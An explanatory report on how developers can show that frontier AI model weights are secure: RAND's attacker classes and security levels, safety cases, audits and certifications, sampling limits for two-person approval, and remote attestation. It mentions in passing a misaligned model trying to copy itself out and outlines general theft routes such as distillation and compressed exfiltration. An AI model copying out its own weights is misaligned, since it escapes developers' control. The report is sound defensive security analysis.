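# Documented Controls and Adversarial Tests as Evidence That AI Model Weights Are Secure

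## Model weights, security levels and safety cases

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or restrictions, so companies that keep their most capable ("frontier") models closed try to keep the weights secret. A security claim is a statement that a named class of attacker will probably fail to steal a particular set of weights within a stated period.

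A developer can support a claim that its model weights are secure in two main ways. In control attestation, it produces documents or an audit to show that it has the protections it is supposed to have. In adversarial testing, it authorises skilled people to attack its defences and report how far they got. Neither means much without some idea of who might attack and what they would gain.

### What a thief gets

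Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so someone who steals the weights avoids the main expense. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on this imbalance and its consequences by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024), is the source of most of the vocabulary in this field. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These figures date from 2024, but the point does not depend on the exact numbers. A thief would still need computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that developers fix before training begins, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

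RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of weights with the theft of research techniques. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone who already has the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. A developer that serves its model over the internet keeps the file on its own machines, where it can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model, but this control depends on holding the only copies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that developers are less able to monitor a model once people run it on their own computers. It also describes how the French company Mistral deliberately released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system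 designed to be outside any one party's control. A thief could post a stolen file in the same way, and a court order against one website would not remove the copies on other people's hard drives. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and perhaps two, that could not be reversed. It cites a Meta language model that leaked online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

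Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the release or unauthorised modification of weights may let people remove any safeguard that the developer trained into the model or deployed with it.

For many models, theft of the weights would be little more than a commercial loss. It matters to the public when the model could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under the policy, the developer of such a model should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by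 using the product or by stealing the weights.

Google argues, roughly, that the actors who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to break into a frontier AI company. That is a fair point about direct theft, but it is less reassuring about leaks, because a capable group could steal the weights and post them online, where those actors could get them.

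RAND leaves out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and protecting particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. For other models, the developer chooses how much to spend on security while other people bear part of the risk. Outsiders therefore have a reason to ask for evidence of security, and RAND's stated purpose was to give them and the developers a shared understanding of "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security".

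### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The rest included government national-security specialists, prominent figures from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press accounts of real attacks.

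From this the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. They included a technique if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it if several experts testified to uses that were not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

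Four of the categories are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding another, less well guarded copy of the weights. The other five are unauthorised physical access, attacks through suppliers, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps or reading a machine's stray emissions), and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device to military takeover.

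Some entries do not involve taking the file. In model distillation, an attacker asks a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers, which copies much of the behaviour without touching the weights. RAND's subject is "theft, copying, or mimicry", so it includes distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US agencies that six China-based AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A developer could lose a good deal this way even if its weights were fully protected from theft. More generally, RAND notes that separate categories often give an attacker independent paths to the weights, so extra spending on software security does not make up for a badly guarded building.

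An intelligence agency may routinely carry out attacks that a hobbyist could not, so RAND sorted attack operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The table shortens the original definitions of the attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Attack operation | People, time and budget | Matching security level |
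|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can probably stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can probably stop most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and skill but significant access | SL3: can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
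| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: can probably stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

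Each budget is for a single operation. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few they care about most. RAND put a disgruntled researcher and a famous hacking group together in OC3 because strong protection against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

Each security level is defined by an outcome, that certain attackers will probably fail. The wording is weaker at the higher levels. SL4 covers only "most" operations of its class, and SL5 requires only that the claim be plausible. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible to achieve. For each level, RAND also drew up a benchmark, separate from the level's definition, that lists the measures it estimated to be the minimum.

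To build the security levels, RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. The scores reflected whether a single operation could succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. The experts judged eight of the 38 vectors probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. The final scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

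The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every existing attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so public records cannot resolve the disagreement. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement, and any claim to have reached SL4 is subject to the same uncertainty.

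AI developers have nonetheless taken up RAND's vocabulary. In April 2026 Google used RAND's levels to recommend protection for its own models and for the field, though it adopted the goals and not the benchmarks. It recommends an intermediate "Security Level 2+" for models that could add to severe harm through weapons, cyber attacks or manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of its research teams. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and for models that automate top-tier research. Anthropic's recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have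 defined five parallel levels for protecting research secrets, based on the same five classes of attacker.

### Two kinds of evidence

Suppose the owner of a building wants to persuade an insurer that burglars will have trouble getting in. She might show a certificate from an inspector who found good locks on all the doors. She might also show a report from a locksmith who spent one night trying to break in and failed.

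Control attestation corresponds to the certificate. A control is any technical, physical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect theft, such as a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights. An attestation is a statement, backed by documents or an audit, that the required controls exist and, in stronger forms, that they also operate.

Adversarial testing covers every authorised attempt to defeat a system's defences. It ranges from penetration tests, in which testers look for exploitable weaknesses, to full red-team exercises, in which a team imitates a particular attacker and pursues that attacker's goal.

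RAND wants both documented controls and adversarial tests. Its SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard, or an equivalent. It also includes well-funded red-teaming by an elite outside team that has access to the design and code and tests for insider threats.

### Safety cases

Certificates and test reports need an accompanying explanation of why, taken together, they show that theft is unlikely. In other dangerous industries, this explanation usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it.

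Safety cases came out of sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following the rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A safety case puts the burden on the developer, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The conclusion must also concern an outcome, so "we followed the standard" and "we tested with the best methods" can appear in a safety case but not as its conclusion. Safety cases suit RAND's levels well because those levels also concern outcomes.

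Critics say safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The method is even newer in frontier AI, and Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a paper for Britain's AI Security Institute, that nobody can yet produce a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They count the choice of notation among the open problems.

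One common notation is claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. The writer puts the main claim at the top, breaks it into subclaims, and continues downwards until each branch ends in a piece of evidence. A very small example for model weights might look like this:

- **Claim:** A criminal group of class OC3 will probably fail to steal the weights of model M in the next twelve months.
  - **Subclaim:** Nobody can copy the weights out of storage without a second person's approval.
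    - **Evidence:** An auditor's report on the approval system.
  - **Subclaim:** An attacker who takes over an employee's laptop cannot get from there to the weights.
    - **Evidence:** A report from a red team that started with such a laptop and failed to reach them.

The auditor's report is control attestation, and the red team's report is adversarial testing. The "arguments" in CAE are the stated reasons why the lower items support the upper ones, and in this example they would need a lot of work. A reviewer using RAND's list would quickly notice that neither subclaim covers the theft of disks from the data centre.

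## Stating a security claim that evidence can test

The claim at the top of that small safety case names a model, a class of attacker and a period, but it is still too vague to test. A reviewer could not tell which copies of the weights it covers, whether the criminals start with a stolen password or with nothing, or how likely "probably" is. Public statements about AI security are often even vaguer. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were "just finishing SL2, getting solidly to SL3". That could mean that the labs had most of the measures on RAND's SL3 list, or that a criminal syndicate attacking them would probably fail, and someone could reasonably believe one but not the other.

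### The parts of a claim

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so the claim has to specify which copies it covers, including whether it covers backups, snapshots from earlier in training and fine-tuned versions. Thiergart mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the security professionals' association ASIS, the code calls for an internal register of every device and location that holds model parameters. A reviewer can check such a register against what is on the network.

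A security claim also depends on which models it covers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top security level, protects "covered models", which each organisation designates for itself. A developer could therefore make an honest claim about its covered models while leaving out a nearly equivalent model.

RAND distinguishes five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use, a public API through which customers send requests to the model, and the premises of a separate organisation that runs the model itself. Securing weights in one environment does not secure them in the others. The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose supports development, training and internal use, and has no connection to the outside world. A developer that also sold access to the model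 would have to serve customers from a copy elsewhere, which would need its own security claim.

The operational capacity classes are convenient shorthand for the attacker, but OC3 combines criminal gangs and insiders, who start from very different positions, so it is better to write a separate claim for each. The claim about insiders also needs a careful boundary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab with a long list of controls, including limits on outgoing data, multi-party access and hardware security keys. The lab's security is "designed to resist non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders", and the description excludes sophisticated insiders and nation states. These exclusions are helpful, but RAND's OC3 includes insiders as well placed as a senior member of the research team, and it is unclear whether a senior researcher with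 ordinary hacking skills counts as unsophisticated. If such a researcher counts as sophisticated, the lab is claiming less than SL3, however many SL3 measures it has.

Two other possible attackers are easy to forget, a country's own intelligence services and the model itself. RAND mostly assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services attack domestic targets. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, though their draft does not yet include measures specific to that threat.

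The access an attacker starts with can completely change a security claim. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has to send them out over the network without getting caught. They calculate the probability of success from the time the transfer takes and a fixed daily chance of detection. Their result applies to the last stage of a theft, so it is not the chance that an outsider steals the weights, and a claim about outsiders is little evidence of what happens once somebody is inside.

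The attacker's budget also leaves out what the attacker already owns. RAND points out that states reuse their tools, so an extra operation may cost them far less than developing everything from scratch. A security team that expects few people to pay for a break-in because it requires a $500,000 software exploit might therefore underestimate the risk from a state that already has one.

A claim involves two lengths of time: how much time the attacker has, and how long the claim remains valid. The first can exceed the second. An OC5 operation lasts years, so a twelve-month claim about OC5 has to cover intruders who were already inside on the first day. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats (skilled groups that keep hidden access to a network) go undiscovered for years, which makes a year without a detected intrusion weak evidence of security. The need for protection may last much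 longer than any one claim. Under the EU Code, it continues until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A security claim should define theft and state whether it also covers leaks or distillation. RAND counted one or two irreversible leaks of leading models by 2024, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft, but the difference hardly matters to anyone worried about misuse. The claim should also avoid defining theft as the removal of the complete file, because Brown and colleagues found that a much smaller compressed copy can still be useful.

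The last part of the claim is the probability of theft that the developer and the public will tolerate. RAND attaches no number to "likely", and developers' wording is often no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, gave one developer a score of zero for quantitative security thresholds. That developer had promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors", a claim that nobody could show to be false.

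A claim that gives a probability of theft should also specify whether it covers one operation or all of them. The operational capacity classes describe single operations, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each of *n* operations independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Five operations with a 10 per cent chance each give the attackers a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that overall chance at 10 per cent, the developer would have to hold each operation's chance of success to about 2 per cent. Real attacks are not independent, since attackers may learn from earlier failures or all run into the same good defence, but a claim that each attack will probably fail is still much weaker than a claim that the weights will probably stay secret.

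Such numbers are useful even if they look more precise than they are. Nobody can measure a 2 per cent chance of theft directly, and a developer may simply pick a figure that sounds respectable. But a reviewer can ask what the figure rests on, and numbers can reveal disagreement between two people who both accept "unlikely" when one means 30 per cent and the other 1 per cent.

### Having the measures and stopping the attacker

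Even with all these parts filled in, "we meet SL3" can mean either that an organisation achieves the level's outcome or that it meets the level's benchmark. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Each is only an estimated minimum, so having everything on the list does not guarantee the outcome. RAND also accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal in a slightly different way, so a missing item does not prove failure. It suggests using a benchmark to spot an organisation that consistently falls short of what experts would expect, a use better suited to raising doubts about security than to settling them.

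The claim "we have the measures" is also partly a matter of judgment. The SL3 list in RAND's report includes a red team with "substantial funding" and a security team with more capacity than at SL2. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company has either.

The EU Code is an attempt to connect the two meanings. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, a developer must name the attackers it intends to resist and adopt the listed measures, though for most of these measures it may use an alternative if it shows that the alternative protects the weights equally well. It must then explain how its measures meet the goal of resisting those attackers, which a list of controls alone does not do.

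It helps to split "we have the measures" once more, since a company can own a control that does not work. The US standards agency NIST makes a similar division. Assessors who follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* ask whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". For model weights, the three claims might look like this:

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
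|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The storage system requires two people to approve any copy of the weights | An inspector finds a storage system without the rule |
| The control operates | Nobody made a copy with only one approval at any time this year | The logs show one such copy |
| The attacker fails | A criminal group of class OC3 would probably not obtain the weights | A group with those resources obtains them, by any route |

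The first two claims concern a particular control, while the third concerns the whole system. The approval rule could work perfectly all year while a thief stole a backup disk, or it could lapse for a month and the attacker could still fail because another defence stopped them. Evidence for one claim in the table therefore needs a further argument before it supports another.

### How far the experts agreed

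The possible strength of that further argument depends on the level, as the wording of the definitions suggests. SL2, SL4 and SL5 are defined by defeating "most" operations, which is a weak requirement for secrets that a developer can lose only once. A system that defeated 60 operations out of 100 would meet it, even though any one of the other 40 would be enough to lose the weights.

The change of verb at SL5 matters even more because it makes the claim much harder to refute. At the lower levels, RAND's phrase is "likely thwart", which a critic can refute by showing that the attackers would probably succeed. At SL5 the phrase becomes "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", so the critic has to show that nobody could plausibly think the system would thwart them. The highest level therefore has the weakest standard of proof, even though it involves the most capable attackers. Thiergart and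 colleagues shorten the SL5 definition to a system that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, and their version is somewhat more demanding because it drops the word "most".

Disagreement among the experts RAND consulted also grew with the security level. They disagreed only slightly about SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection, some wanted slightly less, and others would have added or removed a few measures. They disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 measures were enough and others thought no measures would be.

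The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights incredibly useful, while others considered them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The experts agreed more about which measures belonged on each list than about which mattered most, so a developer that has 95 per cent of the SL4 measures may be missing something minor or the most important measure.

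Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they consulted 20 experts about protecting research secrets. The experts again largely agreed at the two lowest levels. They disagreed about advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray emissions. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. This may be because the intelligence veterans have seen attacks that the others have not, but an outside reviewer has no good way to check.

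For SL1 and SL2, evidence that the listed measures exist and operate is a fairly good reason to expect the outcome. That outcome is modest, since RAND excludes insiders from SL2 even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the inference is reasonable but needs an argument about the particular company. At SL4 and SL5, a completed list is very little evidence of the outcome, because the people who know most about such attacks disagree about what the list achieves. Even Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many controls beyond those in their draft, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

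### A vague claim rewritten

Suppose a developer says "we meet SL3" and means the outcome. For criminal groups, the claim might become:

> During 2027, a group of ten experienced professionals with $1 million, six months and no prior access to the company has at most a 5 per cent chance, per operation, of obtaining a usable copy of the weights of model M. The claim covers every copy under the company's control, including backups and fine-tuned versions, in training, research, internal use and the public API. It excludes copies on partners' premises. A copy is usable if the group could restore most of M's performance for less than a tenth of the cost of training M. The claim does not cover distillation or leaks by staff. The company expects at most three such operations during the year.

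The figures are invented, and a regulator might want stricter ones for a model that could help someone build a weapon. With three operations, the chance of at least one theft in the year could be as high as 14 per cent. The developer would also need a second claim about insiders, because SL3 covers them too.

Several findings would refute this claim or seriously damage it:

- An authorised red team with the same resources or fewer obtains a usable copy. One success does not strictly disprove a 5 per cent claim, but the developer would have to argue that it had just watched a one-in-twenty event.
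- A reviewer finds an open route to the weights that ten professionals could exploit within six months, even if nobody has used it.
- A search turns up a copy on a laptop or forgotten server, outside the defences on which the developer's argument relies.
- Investigators discover, perhaps years later, that a criminal group stole the weights during 2027.
- Researchers show that a copy small enough to slip past the company's monitoring is still usable under the definition.

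If new intelligence showed that criminals were planning 20 operations, the 5 per cent figure would not change, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to as much as 64 per cent. Theft by a foreign intelligence service or a leak from a partner's data centre would not refute the claim, so someone worried about those events would need to ask the developer for a different one.

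## Producing evidence that controls exist and work

A developer that estimates a criminal group's chance of stealing the weights at no more than 5 per cent will have to show, among much else, that its controls exist and work. The strength of that evidence depends on who examined the controls, what they looked at and over what period. For example, a developer could support its claim that two people must approve every copy of the weights with anything from a sentence on its website to a government assessment.

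### From the company's word to a government assessment

The sentence on the website is the weakest evidence, because nobody outside the company has checked whether it is true. It carries some weight, since a company can get into legal trouble for lying to customers or investors, but a reader learns only that the company was willing to say it. Large buyers have often relied on little more. Before the US Defense Department set up CMMC, its certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity, it generally took contractors' word that they met NIST SP 800-171, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Government assessors checked only some contractors.

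If the company hands over its written policy, an outsider can see whether it covers backups, who may approve a copy and what happens in an emergency. An obvious loophole is useful evidence against the claim that the weights are secure. Even a good policy shows only what the company has told its staff to do, not whether they do it.

An auditor examines the systems themselves. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the controls on a single date. The auditor reads the policy, checks the storage system's settings, may watch one request go through, and judges whether the control is in place and suitably designed. If the date is 30 June, for example, the reader learns that the company had a sensible approval system that day, but not whether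 it remained in use afterwards.

A Type II report covers a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor picks some of the copies staff made in that time and checks each for two approvals. This is evidence of operating effectiveness, meaning that the control worked as designed throughout the period. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's security programme for cloud services, accepts a Type II report as enough to apply for its entry-level certification. With either type, the company describes its own controls and decides which systems the report covers, so a clean report on a public chatbot may not cover the research cluster that holds the weights.

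For ISO 27001 certification, an outside certification body audits a company's security management system, meaning how it identifies risks, chooses controls, checks its own work and fixes the problems it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It shows that the company manages security in an orderly way, but the company may have followed its process and decided that two-person approval was not worth the trouble.

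Government schemes give companies less choice over their controls. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests the high-impact baseline of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, as one standard for protecting unreleased weights. FedRAMP High applies that baseline, with some additions, to cloud services. An independent assessor tests the service, and government officials review the results.

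FedRAMP is replacing the name "High" with "Class D" and the term "authorization" with "certification", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under the older route, Rev5. When FedRAMP published that notice in June 2026, it had not yet run a Class D pilot for the replacement, 20x. Under the new rules, cloud providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. A reader will therefore need to see the provider's justification as well as its class.

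Level 3 is the highest tier of the Defense Department's CMMC, and government assessors evaluate compliance. The rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists 24 requirements for Level 3 in addition to those in SP 800-171. They include a security operations centre that runs around the clock and penetration testing at least once a year. But CMMC is meant to protect sensitive government information, so a lab could pass Level 3 on a small network for its defence contracts while keeping its weights elsewhere.

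A developer could hold both FedRAMP and CMMC certificates and still let any one administrator copy the weights, because neither scheme necessarily checks for a two-person rule. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, which lists the controls in each Rev5 class, doesn't assign "dual authorization" to any class, including Class D. The 24 CMMC requirements also omit it, although it appears in the NIST publication from which the Defense Department selected them.

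Automated checks can cover some of the time between audits. A program compares the settings of every storage system with an approved configuration, perhaps every few minutes, and raises an alarm if somebody has turned off the second approval. FedRAMP is moving in this direction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, FedRAMP has criticized the old "continuous monitoring" as amounting to periodic vulnerability scans. The trade news site FedScoop reports that providers must now use automation to keep their certification documents current as their systems change.

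Such a program covers much more of the year than a yearly visit does. However, it covers only the machines it is configured to check, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change the program as well as the setting. It also cannot detect whether the second approver reads the request.

### Assessing the two-person rule

Government assessors mostly work from NIST SP 800-53A or from manuals that NIST derived from it. When NIST announced the draft of the current edition, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it warned that control assessments "are not about checklists". *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) gives the manual's three methods as examine, interview and test.

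The assessor starts with exact statements to confirm or reject. In Ross and Pillitteri's sample procedure for accounts with special powers, the assessor first determines whether the organisation has defined who may hold such an account, and then whether it restricts the accounts to those people. NIST's control for two-person approval similarly requires each organisation to specify which commands or actions need a second person. For model weights, much of the protection depends on this definition. If a developer lists the export command but omits the nightly backup, the control can work perfectly for everything on the list while the backup runs without a second person's approval.

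Examining means reading documents and inspecting systems. The assessor would look at the policy, the storage settings and the list of people who can approve a copy, then match copies in the log against approval records. This might reveal a copy with only one approval, or one whose two approvals came from accounts that belong to the same person. NIST also advises organisations to consider rotating approvers to make collusion harder, so the assessor could look for pairs of colleagues who always approve each other's requests.

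Interviews can reveal habits that don't appear in the records. The assessor might ask approvers what they check before approving a request, and ask engineers what they do when a training run crashes overnight and no one else is available. If approvers accept any request from a colleague they trust, every copy of the weights will have the required two approvals, but the second will add little protection.

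To test the control, the assessor operates it under specified conditions and compares what happens with what should happen. The obvious tests are to try copying a file without approval, with approval, and with approval that the requester gave from a second account. The assessor should also try using an old approval for a different file, and repeat the attempts with the approval server switched off, because some systems allow every request when they cannot reach it. A storage administrator should try to read the disks directly. These tests are narrower than a red-team exercise, which might never test the approval system.

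An assessor does not have to do all of this. Ross and Pillitteri set no minimum number of methods or items, so an assessor can reach a finding of "satisfied" after an afternoon reading the policy or after two weeks of tests. A finding of "other than satisfied" can mean that the control has a problem or merely that the assessor could not get enough information. A reader therefore needs to know the assessment's depth (how closely the assessor looked) and coverage (how much the assessor looked at). Ross and Pillitteri are also clear that an assessment evaluates a claim of "compliance" with the requirements, which leaves open whether compliant organisations suffer fewer thefts.

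### What a clean sample shows

At NIST's basic level of coverage, the assessor examines a representative sample. A sample can provide much less assurance than it seems to when the control guards model weights.

Suppose staff skipped the second approval for a fraction *p* of all copies, and an auditor picks *n* copies at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − *p* of being in order, so the probability that all of them are in order is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided the sample is small compared with the total. The auditor finds no deviations and wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so:

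*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Copies checked, with no deviations | 95% upper limit on the deviation rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For samples of more than about 30, dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same answer.

An auditor of expense claims can accept a limit of 4.9 per cent because a few unsigned claims cost little, but a thief may need only one unapproved copy of the weights. If staff made 1,000 copies in a year, a clean sample of 60 is compatible with nearly 50 copies that had no second approval. Engineers in a hurry would presumably have made most of those, so a deviation rate of 4.9 per cent is not a 4.9 per cent chance of theft. But if exactly one of the 1,000 copies was unapproved, and it was the theft, a random sample of 60 would have a 6 per cent chance of including it. The auditor would need to check 950 copies to have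 a 95 per cent chance.

At that point it makes more sense to check them all, which software can do by comparing the whole copy log with the approval records. This removes sampling error, but the log may still be incomplete. A competent thief would try to keep the copy out of the log or use a colleague's account to approve it, and neither a sample nor a full check of the log would reveal the theft. To find copies missing from the log, the auditor needs a second source, such as the storage system's own record of large reads.

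A developer can also make the second approval technically necessary. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between people so that no one person can complete the operation alone. The assessor would then spend less time counting past approvals and more time checking that nobody can reassemble the secret or find an unencrypted copy.

### Remote attestation

Audits depend heavily on records that the company's own staff and systems produce. Remote attestation, which despite its name does not involve an auditor, replaces some of that trust with a signature from a chip. It is part of confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the rest of the machine, including its administrators, while the chip is working on the data. For an AI accelerator, the specialised chip that runs a model, the process goes roughly like this:

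1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip, where the host computer cannot read it.
2. As the chip starts up, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Any change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. A distant computer sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that its hardware protects, which prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one.
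4. The distant computer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint is on a list of approved versions. Only then does it release the key that decrypts the weights.

A valid signature is good evidence that a genuine chip started up with approved firmware. Some systems also fingerprint the programs that handle the weights. An outsider with the right access could repeat the check every hour without visiting the data centre, which no SOC 2 auditor can do.

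The signature does not show that the approved code is safe, because the code's fingerprint will match the list even if the code has a flaw that lets an attacker read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker who controls the host combines permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

Physical attacks are another gap. The chip has to decrypt data to compute with it, so someone with the chip in a laboratory may be able to read the weights from it. Someone who extracts the signing key could forge the evidence. An attacker who altered the chip during manufacture could get round every later check.

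As of March 2026, the technology was usable but immature for this purpose. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators varied in what they offered and that no current design could prevent composition attacks. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification still depended on a protected area of the host's main processor, so the accelerator could not be secured on its own. The manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks.

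A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC removes the main processor from the components that users have to trust, and has the firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. Developers could also bundle operations into larger units and verify that these cannot leak data, separately or together. They could do this without waiting for chip makers, though it may complicate their own software. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Today's chips could already provide useful evidence for the previous section's claim about criminals, but a claim about a state that can tamper with hardware would need much more.

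### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues make these points in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a version 0.1 draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. The group wants frontier labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53: it reprints existing controls and adds guidance or fills in values that NIST left blank. It covers 43 controls in ten families, counting NIST's numbered "enhancements" as controls; one of the 43 comes from a related NIST publication on supply chains. The controls include dual authorisation, which FedRAMP's Class D leaves out. The overlay focuses on operations on the most sensitive models and their encryption keys, and requires at least one of the two people involved in any operation on the weights to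 come from the top tier of a five-tier vetting scheme.

Thiergart and colleagues chose these 43 controls because they take years to prepare, so labs need to start on them early. A lab cannot easily add electromagnetic shielding to a finished building, and a customer who wants a new security feature in a chip has to ask for it before the manufacturer completes the design. The full overlay is meant to build on Impact Level 6, a Defense Department baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High.

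The draft has more to say about what to build than about how to prove that it works, but it does ask for several kinds of proof:

- Accelerators must support remote attestation, and the organisation must verify the results continuously and keep logs that reveal tampering.
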